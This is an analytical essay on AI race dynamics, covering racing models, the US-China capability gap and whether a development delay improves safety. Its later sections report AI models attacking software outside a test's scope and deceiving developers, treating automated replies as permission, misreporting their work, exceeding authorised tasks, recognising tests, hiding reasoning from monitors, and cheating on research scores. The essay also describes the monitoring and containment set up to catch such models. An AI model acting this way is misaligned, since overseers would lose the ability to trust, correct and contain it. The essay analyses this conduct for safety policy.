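Participants in an experiment behaved much like the hostile laggard. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that they chose unsafe development more often when they were behind, and that they also responded to their opponent's previous move. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which tests language models in this kind of game, describes the rules. A safe move advances a company by 1 and an unsafe move by 1.5. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, for an average of nine rounds. The experiment is some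 evidence that falling behind in itself makes people reckless, though a player who loses a game has much less at stake than a government that causes a catastrophe.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) qualifies the finding that information about rivals increases the danger. When states learn each other's capabilities, they compete less if they are far apart but cut safety drastically if they are close. Overall, public information is less risky than private information unless a small lead almost guarantees victory. In the 2013 model the highest score always wins, which helps explain why openness looks so dangerous there. A state that overestimates its rival may also put too much into speed, so a leader who exaggerates a rival's progress to win support for a faster programme could make a disaster more likely.

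The number of competitors matters in another way if they share limited resources. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. In their model, splitting the same total among more firms moves resources from safety to speed. Above a critical number of firms, all of them keep racing even though each would expect to be worse off if it reached AGI. Mergers, binding commitments and a cautious public project can each help in some circumstances.

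### When rivals can respond

Unlike the 2013 model, the two-firm model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* lets the firms move repeatedly. The firms care only about profit, but they may still restrain themselves because a disaster would end that profit permanently.

Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, and g the speed at which safety improves. The top speed of development is 1, so a firm that races advances 1 − g faster than one that keeps pace with safety. If both firms race rather than keep pace, each firm's profit grows faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If the rival will race regardless, a firm that slows down loses (1 − g)α in profit growth. The firms' choices depend on how these two amounts compare with a suitable average of the disaster rate during a race.

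For example, let α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5. If the disaster rate is below 0.5, the firms can't sustain a slowdown. If it is above 1, all-out racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival didn't. Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and pacing are stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

At a rate of 0.9 and with one particular discount rate, measured in units of starting profit, permanent pacing is worth 0.40 to each of two level firms and racing is worth 0.34, so both would prefer to pace. But a firm with a small lead that slows down while its rival races gets 0.3396, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would get by racing too. In a race like this, fear of being overtaken creates the danger, since the firms would slow down if each could count on the other to do the same.

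Faster progress on safety and greater patience make pacing easier to sustain, but secrecy makes it harder. If a firm can hide its progress for a time L, it can gain a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival notices. Placing outside evaluators in each company could shorten that time. The 2013 model doesn't capture this benefit of openness because its teams choose only once and so can't respond when a rival speeds up.

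A leader can also offer a laggard something in return for restraint. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, describe a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. The pact needs no outside enforcer if both sides gain by keeping it. When being ahead is very valuable, however, it works only if the gap between the two sides is neither too wide nor too narrow.

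A rival's response can decide whether a delay is worthwhile. In the earlier example with e = 0.5, launching now was worth 0.70, and delay cut the company's own risk from 30 to 10 per cent. Suppose the rival sees the company slow down and becomes more careful, so that its launch carries a 20 per cent risk and its chance of launching first is 20 per cent. Delay is then worth 0.80. But if the rival gambles on getting ahead, its launch risk might rise to 60 per cent and its chance of launching first to 50 per cent, and delay is then worth only 0.55. A company therefore needs to know how its rival would react to a delay, as well as how far behind the rival is now.

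### Whether a worse catastrophe deters anyone

It seems natural that developers would become more careful as the possible disaster grew. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that they might not. Suppose that the first AI is aligned with probability π and is then worth V to the player that deploys it, who also pays a cost I. The other player gets nothing. If the AI is misaligned, both players lose D. Their expected payoffs are:

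- πV − (1 − π)D − I for the player that deploys first
- −(1 − π)D for the other player

The loss from disaster is the same whoever deploys first, so it cancels out when a player compares going first with letting the other do so. Deploying first is better whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is. With π = 0.7, V = 2, I = 1 and D = 10, the first player's expected payoff is −2.6 and the other's is −3. If D rises to 100, the payoffs are −29.6 and −30. Both would be much better off if nobody deployed, but each would still rather go first. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a country that holds its fire can expect to survive.

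The result is even worse if a player thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. The advantage of going first grows by D times the difference between the two chances of alignment, an amount Tan calls the "saviour premium". If a company gives its own AI a 70 per cent chance of being aligned and its rival's 60 per cent, the premium is 1 when D = 10 and 10 when D = 100. The people most afraid of a catastrophe can therefore have the strongest reason to launch before a rival they distrust.

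Tan's conclusion depends on assuming that if one player holds back, the other will launch at the same time anyway. In the break-even formula without the saviour premium, this means q = 1 and r = p0, so launching is better if there is any enmity. If the rival might also wait, or might launch a safer system later, D no longer cancels out. Tan defends the assumption on the grounds that the model describes a race already under way. The assumption fits a company that knows its rival is about to launch, but not one that is only guessing.

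*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* lets states choose between pausing and racing, and finds that a worse catastrophe can deter them. It assumes that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe and that pausing carries none. The result can take four forms:

- If both states fear catastrophe enough, both pause.
- If both fear losing more, both race. This is most likely when they are nearly level.
- If their fears are more evenly balanced, each will pause only if it trusts the other to do so.
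- If the leader fears catastrophe but the laggard sees a chance to win, the leader pauses and the laggard races.

In the model, a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W and a catastrophe −C. On the scale used in the break-even formula, enmity is then W/(1 + C). If losing the race means losing everything (W = 1), enmity is 0.5 when C = 1 but only 0.1 when C = 9. Greater fear of catastrophe has the same effect as lower enmity, which also makes the 2013 race safer. The effect depends on how bad the states believe a catastrophe would be, so evidence of danger could make a pause possible even if the real danger stays the same.

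The models' results differ mainly because they rest on different assumptions about what happens when one side waits. Assuming that a pause is perfectly safe favours pausing, while Tan's assumption that the rival will launch anyway favours racing.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the usual case for racing is self-defeating. It assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally to survive. The paper accepts both assumptions for the sake of argument, and claims that they make a race extremely dangerous.

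Racing could lead to war. If an American superintelligence could disable China's nuclear deterrent, China would have a strong reason to attack the project before it was finished, and the United States would struggle to keep such a large project secret. If China could spy on the project, it might instead steal the research and keep up. China might also not attack if it expected to win the race, but the race would then be so close that the United States had no time to spare for safety.

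Another danger is loss of control. Katzke and Futerman think that superintelligence could give a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew very quickly, because slower growth could give rivals time to catch up or intervene. But control methods are most likely to fail during rapid growth, because developers would have little time to adapt them. Even if the system stayed under control, the people in charge of it could stage a coup and end the democracy that the race was meant to protect.

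Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does too, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. They illustrate this with payoffs of 10 each if both states cooperate and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that thinks the other will cooperate with probability x expects 10x from cooperating and 1 + x from racing, so it should cooperate if x is above 1/9, or about 11 per cent. If mutual cooperation were worth only 2.5, x would have to be above two-thirds. Katzke and Futerman are right that inspections need not be perfect, but how good they must be depends on how much worse a race is than cooperation.

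Katzke and Futerman's argument has limits, as their own example shows. In the example, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad. A state that puts survival first will therefore build it. The dangers of war and of a seizure of power at home could reverse this choice. If each added an independent 10 per cent risk, the total risk of building would be about 27 per cent, and holding back would be better. But Katzke and Futerman don't estimate these risks, and they say they take no position on how likely loss of control is.

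The assumptions behind a race therefore make both winning and losing more dangerous, but they don't establish which danger grows more. A government that wants dominance as well as survival, and is confident it can control its system, might still prefer to be the only one racing. Katzke and Futerman rule this out by assuming that states seek security rather than conquest. Their argument is strongest against people who say they want only security but believe that everything depends on who builds the first superintelligence.

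*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that when one country races, its opponents become more likely to race too. A country that estimates q by assuming its rival will go ahead anyway may therefore be partly measuring the effect of its own policy. This is a good reason not to start a race, but a weaker reason to hold back once a hostile rival is close to launching, because by then there may be too little time to build the trust that a shared pause would need.

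## How large the lead is and what a delay would cost it

A company that delays alone has to stay ahead of its nearest rival, usually another American company. If the United States slowed all its companies together, they would only have to stay ahead of foreign rivals, mainly in China. Amodei says the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Freedom Bunker reports that he thinks they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

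### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI, a research organisation, has made the most systematic measurements of the lead. It combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day since 2023, Epoch takes the best Chinese model's score and works out how long ago an American model first beat it, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. In data up to December 2025, the gap averaged 7 months and ranged from 4 to 14. It peaked just before May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which was then 14 months old. In December 2025 no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released that April, so the gap was about 8 months.

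Epoch also measures how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail closed ones. That lag is close to the lag of Chinese models behind American ones, but it isn't independent evidence, because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed.

Britain's AI Security Institute reported a smaller gap in mid-2026. It found that Chinese models such as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The Chinese company Moonshot claimed that its Kimi K3 was comparable to the best American models, but a joint American and British government assessment put it closer to six months behind in cyber capabilities, CFR reports.

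Stanford's AI Index, quoted by Futurism, put the top American model only 2.7 per cent ahead in March 2026. That figure measures a gap in scores on a quality ranking, not how many months China would need to close it. It is compatible with the lead of six to nine months that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, estimated in June, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

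### Why release dates can mislead

Epoch's gap measures how long ago the leader had the follower's current capabilities. A developer considering a delay needs the forward-looking gap, which scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* defines as the time the follower will take to reach today's frontier. The two gaps are equal only if the follower improves as fast as the leader did. The forward-looking gap is harder to estimate because it depends on the chips, staff and AI assistance the follower will have.

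A single measurement of the gap also depends partly on when models are released, because releases come weeks or months apart. Between Chinese releases, the measured gap can grow by a day every day, then drop suddenly when a new model comes out.

A larger problem is that companies don't release everything they have. According to a December 2026 analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. The analysis therefore adds two months to the American lead, a personal estimate that would raise Epoch's average to about nine months. Freedom Bunker reports that people familiar with both American companies claim the companies have unreleased models far more capable than any they have released. These models matter most for the choice between launch and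 delay, because a company can launch a model inside its own laboratory.

### How much of China's progress comes from copying

ChinaTalk mainly examines how Chinese AI would develop if American AI slowed down. It starts with an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, that leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Judging by how capabilities have grown with computing power, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months.

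The actual lead is about half that. IFP attributes the difference to distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a more capable one, and estimates that it recovers about 6.5 months. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* compares the effect to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. The fourfold figure follows if each doubling of computing power is worth the same number of months. A factor of 16 is four doublings, so each is worth 3.25 months, and 6.5 months is two doublings, or a factor of four.

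ChinaTalk suspects that copying shortens China's lag by somewhat more than 6.5 months, because distillation is only one form of it. A company that waits a few months can also buy the same training data and practice environments far more cheaply, and learn which research ideas have worked. ChinaTalk estimates that China is 6 to 7 months behind with copying and would be 13 to 14 months behind without it.

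Other researchers have reached similar figures. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft thinks that a gap of three to six months could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. In an experiment described in the same article, a small DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent after it learned from 800,000 examples produced by a stronger model. But a large gain on one test doesn't show that distillation transfers a full range of abilities. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls the evidence patchy and tentatively concludes that distillation could cut the computing power needed severalfold, though probably not tenfold.

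Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, accepts that distillation helps but denies that it is the main driver of Chinese progress. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* finds the impact of the distillation that Anthropic reported "very mixed". Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, reports another explanation, that Chinese companies use their chips more efficiently. ChinaTalk doubts this because companies with more chips can run more experiments and should find efficient methods at least as fast.

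The steadiness of the gap is also inconclusive. America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that a consistent lag of a few months fits a cycle of copying better than independent innovation. Epoch instead explains it by the gap in computing power, which has also stayed roughly constant.

Attempts to stop copying may provide better evidence. Anthropic says its new safeguards have cut the data that distillers harvest by 90 to 99 per cent. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, then missed its November target for GLM-5.5, partly because of such safeguards, according to an anonymous source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. If the source is right, Zhipu depended on copying for at least some of its speed. However, it released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, the same month. Chinese companies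 may also find ways round the safeguards. ChinaTalk notes that users can still see the code an American model writes and the actions it takes, even when the company hides the model's reasoning.

Chip controls complicate this test because they tightened at the same time. A US rule that took effect on 19 November restricts Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. IFP estimates that this remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's AI computing power, according to Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. If each doubling of computing power is worth 3.25 months, losing all remote access would add only a little over a month to the American lead. The effect on particular companies could be much larger. Moonshot, which prefers to rent overseas, reportedly expects to go a year or more between major releases, up from six months, if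 it loses that access entirely. Ahmed (2026) writes in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months.

### Two ways to slow down

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, argue that what matters is how large the gap would be if America slowed down. ChinaTalk gives different answers for two kinds of slowdown.

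One kind of delay limits what companies can use to make progress, such as computing power or AI systems that do AI research. ChinaTalk expects American companies to lose a chunk of their lead this way, but probably not all of it. Under the doubling rule, if they gave up half their computing power, their advantage would fall from 16 times to 8 times, and the lead it should produce would fall from 13 months to 9.75. If copying still halved that lead, the actual lead would shrink from 6.5 months to about 4.9. This rough calculation covers only a cut in computing power, and a full stop would shrink the lead further.

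The other kind lets companies keep building but makes them hold each finished model back for longer. ChinaTalk expects this to preserve the gap between American and Chinese companies' best models, and perhaps widen it. If copying American models saves Chinese companies six months, and American companies hold their models for an extra six months, the Chinese companies lose about six months of new models to learn from. The public might still see the gap between released models shrink.

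A company that finished a superintelligence and then stopped developing would no longer be moving ahead. By IFP's figures, a Chinese company might match the system in about 6.5 months if it could copy it, or about 13 months if it had nothing American to copy. The actual time would probably fall in between, since the Chinese company could still learn from older American models. The developer therefore has a reason to keep the system's outputs away from rivals during a delay.

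We can use these leads to get rough values of q, the chance that a rival launches first. Suppose, for illustration, that the lead over the nearest American rival is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 4 months, and the lead over China anything from 4 to 14 months, the range Epoch found. Suppose also that the company does not improve its capabilities during the delay, and that the rival keeps its pace and launches as soon as it catches up.

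| Length of delay | q for an American rival | q for a Chinese rival |
|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 0.35 | 0 |
| 3 months | 0.75 | 0 |
| 6 months | 1 | 0.20 |
| 12 months | 1 | 0.80 |

In the original example, the break-even value of q was 0.33 if the rival's success would be half as bad as a catastrophe and 0.67 if it would be no worse than the company's own. On these assumptions, a six-month delay would be acceptable against a Chinese rival even at the lower figure, provided every American company waited too. Against an American rival, a company acting alone could, at the higher figure, accept a delay of six weeks but not three months. If that rival were as careful as the company and its success no worse, the company would have no reason to rush.

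### Domestic rivals that do not slow

Google kept releasing models while Anthropic and OpenAI held some of theirs back. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Google says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents. In September, a Google employee, Logan Kilpatrick, said the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement".

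Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and it came within 0.6 points of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, with Mythos restricted to vetted organisations. Three weeks later, Anthropic announced its six-week training delay and said it was holding new frontier releases until it got better at detecting misuse.

Google's frequent releases don't show how fast its research is moving, and it may have stronger models in reserve. But they give Anthropic no reason to assume that Google will wait for it. Withholding models also does little to slow American rivals if they don't depend on copying. Amodei has said Anthropic probably gave up a significant part of a several-month lead by withholding its Mythos models.

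A law would remove much of this problem by making American companies wait together. Lifland estimates that a 60–90 day wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, which might use up less than a third of a seven-month lead over China. A company that waited that long alone could lose its whole lead over its rivals.

### What safety rules cost

Most safety rules would cost far less than a delay. Astral Codex Ten's 2025 post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* examines laws that require companies to publish safety policies, test for dangerous capabilities and protect whistleblowers. It estimates that testing would cost perhaps $25 million, about a thousandth of the cost of a large training run, which might be $25 billion or more. People at AI companies suggested 1 per cent once staff time, complexity and delay were included. Later rules, such as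 outside audits, might add another 1 per cent.

A tenfold American advantage in computing power would then fall to about 9.8 times. At 3.25 months per doubling, this would shorten the American lead by about three days. Astral Codex Ten contrasts this loss with the effect of proposals to sell China advanced chips, which could cut the advantage to about two times. By the same rule, that would shorten the lead by seven and a half months. Anyone concerned mainly with the lead should therefore care much more about chip sales than about safety tests.

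The 1–2 per cent estimate doesn't cover a mandatory wait or a cap on computing power, so it can't show that either would have only a small effect. Astral Codex Ten also argues that safety rules might lengthen the lead, because rules that make companies secure their data centres against escaping AI also make it harder for spies to get in.

### Whether any lead would feel large enough

Zilan Qian, a researcher at the AI governance organisation GovAI, doubts that a longer lead would make Americans willing to slow down. On a trip to Washington, several people told her that the United States needed to get further ahead before it could be comfortable slowing down. When she asked how far would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. She thinks the implicit answer is that more is always better.

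Qian argues that people who fear China's progress keep changing their reasons. When tests show China behind, they point to its engineers, electricity or data instead. She answers that these advantages are smaller than they look or matter little at the frontier. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but electricity can't replace the advanced chips it lacks. Of 100 leading Chinese-origin AI researchers who were at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025.

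She is probably right that a lead with no stated purpose will never seem sufficient. The break-even formula suggests a target. A lead is large enough for a particular delay if it keeps the chance of a rival launching first below q*. People would still disagree about the inputs, but they would have to say how long a delay they wanted and what they expected it to achieve.

### Theft and self-improvement

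Past gaps are a poor guide to the danger of theft. A rival that stole a finished model's weights wouldn't have to repeat the training, so it could erase the lead at once. Holding a model back protects it from distillation but gives thieves more time to steal it. If security is weak, q could therefore be high even when every rival is a year behind.

Recursive self-improvement could lengthen or shorten the lead. Epoch expects companies with more computing power to run more of the best AI systems as researchers, which could widen the gap even if the difference in computing power stays the same. According to Freedom Bunker, METR attributes perhaps 80 per cent of the recent doubling in Anthropic's rate of progress to AI doing AI research.

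A leader gives up this advantage while it pauses. If a rival seven months behind also doubled its speed, it could reach the leader's current position in three and a half months. A delay late in development could therefore shrink the lead more than a delay of the same length today.

### From today's models to a superintelligence

All the measured gaps are between systems well short of superintelligence. The order could change if the final steps depended on a new method that a smaller company discovered first. Epoch doubts that companies with a tenth of the leaders' computing power can fully compete, but says a breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models could change that. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several other companies produced their own within months, some with far less computing power.

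If superintelligence arrives in the 2030s, today's lead may be a poor predictor of who will build it. In April 2026, before the latest controls, Epoch expected the gap between China and the United States not to narrow much for two or three years, but was less certain about later years. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), calls 2027 "a critical year" for showing whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs.

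A rival's willingness to launch matters too. Astral Codex Ten claims that Chinese leaders mostly don't believe in superintelligence and care more about putting ordinary AI to use in factories and weapons. If so, q could be low even if the gap closed. But a rival with a weaker system could still launch first, while a more capable and more careful company was testing its own, and the weaker system might be powerful enough to escape correction.

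## What a delay would buy in safety

A delay is useful to the extent that it lowers the risk of a launch from p0 to p1. Nobody can measure that reduction for a superintelligence before one exists, so people have to estimate it from how often the models of 2026 misbehave and how quickly developers have improved them. The estimate could be wrong in either direction. A superintelligence could hide its faults and resist repair far better than any current model, but it might also understand people's wishes better and help them find faults in other systems.

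### How well aligned the strongest models are

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it in a simulated security exercise, with the filters that normally block hacking switched off. Help Net Security reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) that Astra often attacked software outside the exercise, sometimes by deceiving the software's developers. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs. Of two older OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra still occasionally completed an attack after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local parts of the simulation were in scope.

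Astra often asked for permission, which the older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Developers want systems to ask first, but asking gives little protection if a system treats almost any reply as approval.

Other companies' models have similar faults. After declaring a security incident, AISI reviewed 122 of its test runs and found 19 cases in which an agent went beyond the limits of the test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. All 19 came from 10 runs, and the great majority of runs went as intended.

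OpenAI's own results for Astra are much more favourable. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI concludes that Astra is better aligned. Both results could be correct, because OpenAI measured ordinary work, while AISI built its test around the kind of situation that had already led to incidents. A more capable model is better able to finish an attack it has begun, so part of the rise from 6.3 to 29.2 per cent may reflect skill. But AISI also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often, so skill probably doesn't explain all of it.

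AISI's result is the more worrying one for a launch decision. A system can improve on average while its rare, severe failures become more common, and just one of them could cause a catastrophe.

### The release OpenAI shelved

More time doesn't always produce a better-aligned model. In late September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the new model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. In some tests it misreported what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without asking anyone.

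Earlier models often gave up before finishing a task, and GPT-6.1 Astra did this less, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its limits and having it push through obstacles. If she is right, developers can't keep the model within its limits just by training it harder to finish its work, because that training may be part of why it exceeds them.

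Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Its developers therefore had about seven more weeks. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks that Mowshowitz quotes at length, states that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles from its reports on its work. It was also the first model OpenAI had released that met the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

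The seven weeks were apparently enough to produce a model that OpenAI would release, but not one clearly better aligned than its existing model. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thinks similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading and alignment to become harder as models improve. He has a point even if the tests are accurate, because alignment has to improve as models become more capable just to keep the danger constant.

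### What OpenAI's pauses changed

OpenAI has also stopped work on its most capable models twice. Both pauses were mainly about containing models and watching them more closely.

The August pause followed the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra might be exceptionally good at hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that for two weeks the company stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its behaviour, on the latest models it intended to release. It also postponed its largest planned training run while it ran smaller ones to check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment.

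During this period, OpenAI strengthened the barriers between its models and the internet, and extended its monitoring. Automated detectors now look for signs of trouble inside the model while it works and pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems. If those systems find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert staff, who are expected to stop the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI also began using its main alignment methods at more stages of training.

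The monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed for the work it covers. Even if it covered everything OpenAI did, it would shorten the company's lead by slightly less than a month, based on the earlier rule that each doubling of computing power is worth 3.25 months.

Before Astra's release, OpenAI wrote that it believed the safeguards its public products had at the time of the Hugging Face attack would have prevented it. A short pause can achieve a lot in such a case, because the developer only has to extend safeguards it already has. Nobody yet has comparable proven safeguards for a superintelligence.

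The August work left gaps, and in September a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training again, used teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its research systems, and repaired the previously unknown weaknesses they found. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October. By then OpenAI had also improved its monitoring and its means of shutting models down. OpenAI says the search found no trivial way for agents to reach the internet while hiding from the monitors, which is encouraging but doesn't rule out more difficult routes.

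Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. During a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several more weaknesses, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

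Better containment lowers the chance of an accidental launch from inside a laboratory, but it does much less to make a deliberate launch safe. A safe deliberate launch requires a better-aligned system, and the two pauses provide little evidence of how quickly alignment can improve.

### Letting AI do the alignment work

The most hopeful evidence comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They built automated researchers out of Claude Opus 4.8 and asked them to correct ten faults in small open models, one at a time:

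- sycophancy, or agreeing with a user's mistaken belief
- obeying harmful requests disguised to get past a refusal
- following instructions hidden in material the model is processing
- seeking power
- deception
- making claims that a source doesn't support
- social bias
- revealing private information
- reward hacking, or exploiting a flawed measure of success
- hiding uncertainty

Five automated researchers worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each researcher read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and shared its score with the others. They weren't allowed to copy a stronger model's behaviour or use the test questions.

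Each method was scored on how much of the gap to a perfect result it closed on each test. If a model told the truth 60 per cent of the time before training and 80 per cent after, the method had closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the scores from three to five tests using a geometric mean, so a method that closed half the gap on three tests and did nothing on the fourth scored zero overall. This forced the automated researchers to look for broad improvements.

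The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on a test the automated researchers had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger, and mostly kept working in conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour. But they left much of each problem unsolved. In comparison runs on sycophancy, the full set-up closed only 23 to 29 per cent of the gap.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods. Each had up to eight hours, and together they produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten faults. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Giving the automated researchers a human idea to start from didn't help them.

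The contest was uneven because people submitted an idea without seeing how it performed, while the automated researchers could revise theirs repeatedly. The automated score was also the best of about 150 attempts, so it probably included some luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the result as a direct comparison, and they add that researchers at leading companies might have done better. They claim only that AI can test ideas on a scale people can't match. The AI was also much cheaper, at roughly $4 an hour against the $150 they paid each person.

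Another of their experiments is closer to what a developer would do during a delay. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the improved version scored 65 per cent on an alignment audit, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training. This is impressive for such a short search, but Sonnet was trying to raise the model's score on that same audit, and the early version had already received some alignment training. The experiment also provides little evidence about whether a model could repair a successor far more capable than itself.

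### Faults that nobody can measure yet

Automated researchers need a score they can work to raise. Chen and colleagues warn that some faults have no test, either because they are new or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to write one. They also didn't check whether their improvements would last through a long period of further training on other tasks.

How much a delay achieves therefore depends on how much of the risk people can measure. Suppose that launching now carries a 30 per cent risk, with 20 percentage points from measurable faults and 10 from faults nobody can test for. If three months of automated work removed 80 per cent of the measurable risk, the total would fall to 14 per cent. If only 10 points were measurable and 20 were not, the same work would reduce the total to 22 per cent. With the rival from the original example (r = 0.40, e = 0.5), the break-even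 chance of being overtaken is 0.29 in the first case and 0.17 in the second.

Some alignment research may also produce convincing results that are wrong. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) say an automated programme could fail because the AI doing the research sabotages it, or because nobody finds a solution. But they focus on the danger that, even if the AI is honest, people and AI systems may miss the same errors and conclude that the next system is safe. This could happen because much alignment research involves vague questions whose answers are hard to check.

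A developer that knows it has failed to align its system can keep waiting or discard it, but one that mistakenly believes it has succeeded will launch. Suppose a company thinks a delay has cut its risk from 30 to 10 per cent when the risk is still 30 per cent. If the same rival has a 20 per cent chance of overtaking it, the company would value the delay at 0.78. The true value would be 0.62, less than the 0.70 from launching at once.

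Automated systems may also cheat. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of their 1,601 automated attempts. Most of these resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, and none produced a method that the study reported. A system that tried harder to cheat could do more harm during a hurried delay, when people have less time to check its work.

### Models that recognise tests

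More testing is one of the main benefits of a delay, but it is less useful if a model can tell when it is being tested. Transformer, an AI news site, describes GPT-6 Astra as remarkably aware of being evaluated, and GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this awareness. AISI calls the same problem the main limitation of its results, since Astra might have behaved differently after noticing that its surroundings were simulated.

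Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 30 per cent chance that a system is misaligned. An aligned system passes every test, while a misaligned one passes every test it recognises and fails half of those it doesn't.

| Share of tests the system recognises | Chance it is misaligned after passing five tests | Passes needed to bring that chance below 2% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 5 |
| 50% | 9% | 11 |
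| 90% | 25% | 60 |
| All | 30% | no number is enough |

A delay would give a developer time to run many more tests, and at 90 per cent it could still learn what it needs from them. The developer would have to use the delay to gather a different kind of evidence at 100 per cent.

Many models reason in words before answering, and developers read this reasoning for signs of bad intentions. But Transformer reports that Astra can alter its visible reasoning to hide incriminating information, and GPT-6.2 Astra was better at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests. Mowshowitz accepts that monitors can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape when they see the model's actions as well as its reasoning. But he expects the reasoning to lose most of its value soon, and he sees no sign that OpenAI has a plan to prevent this.

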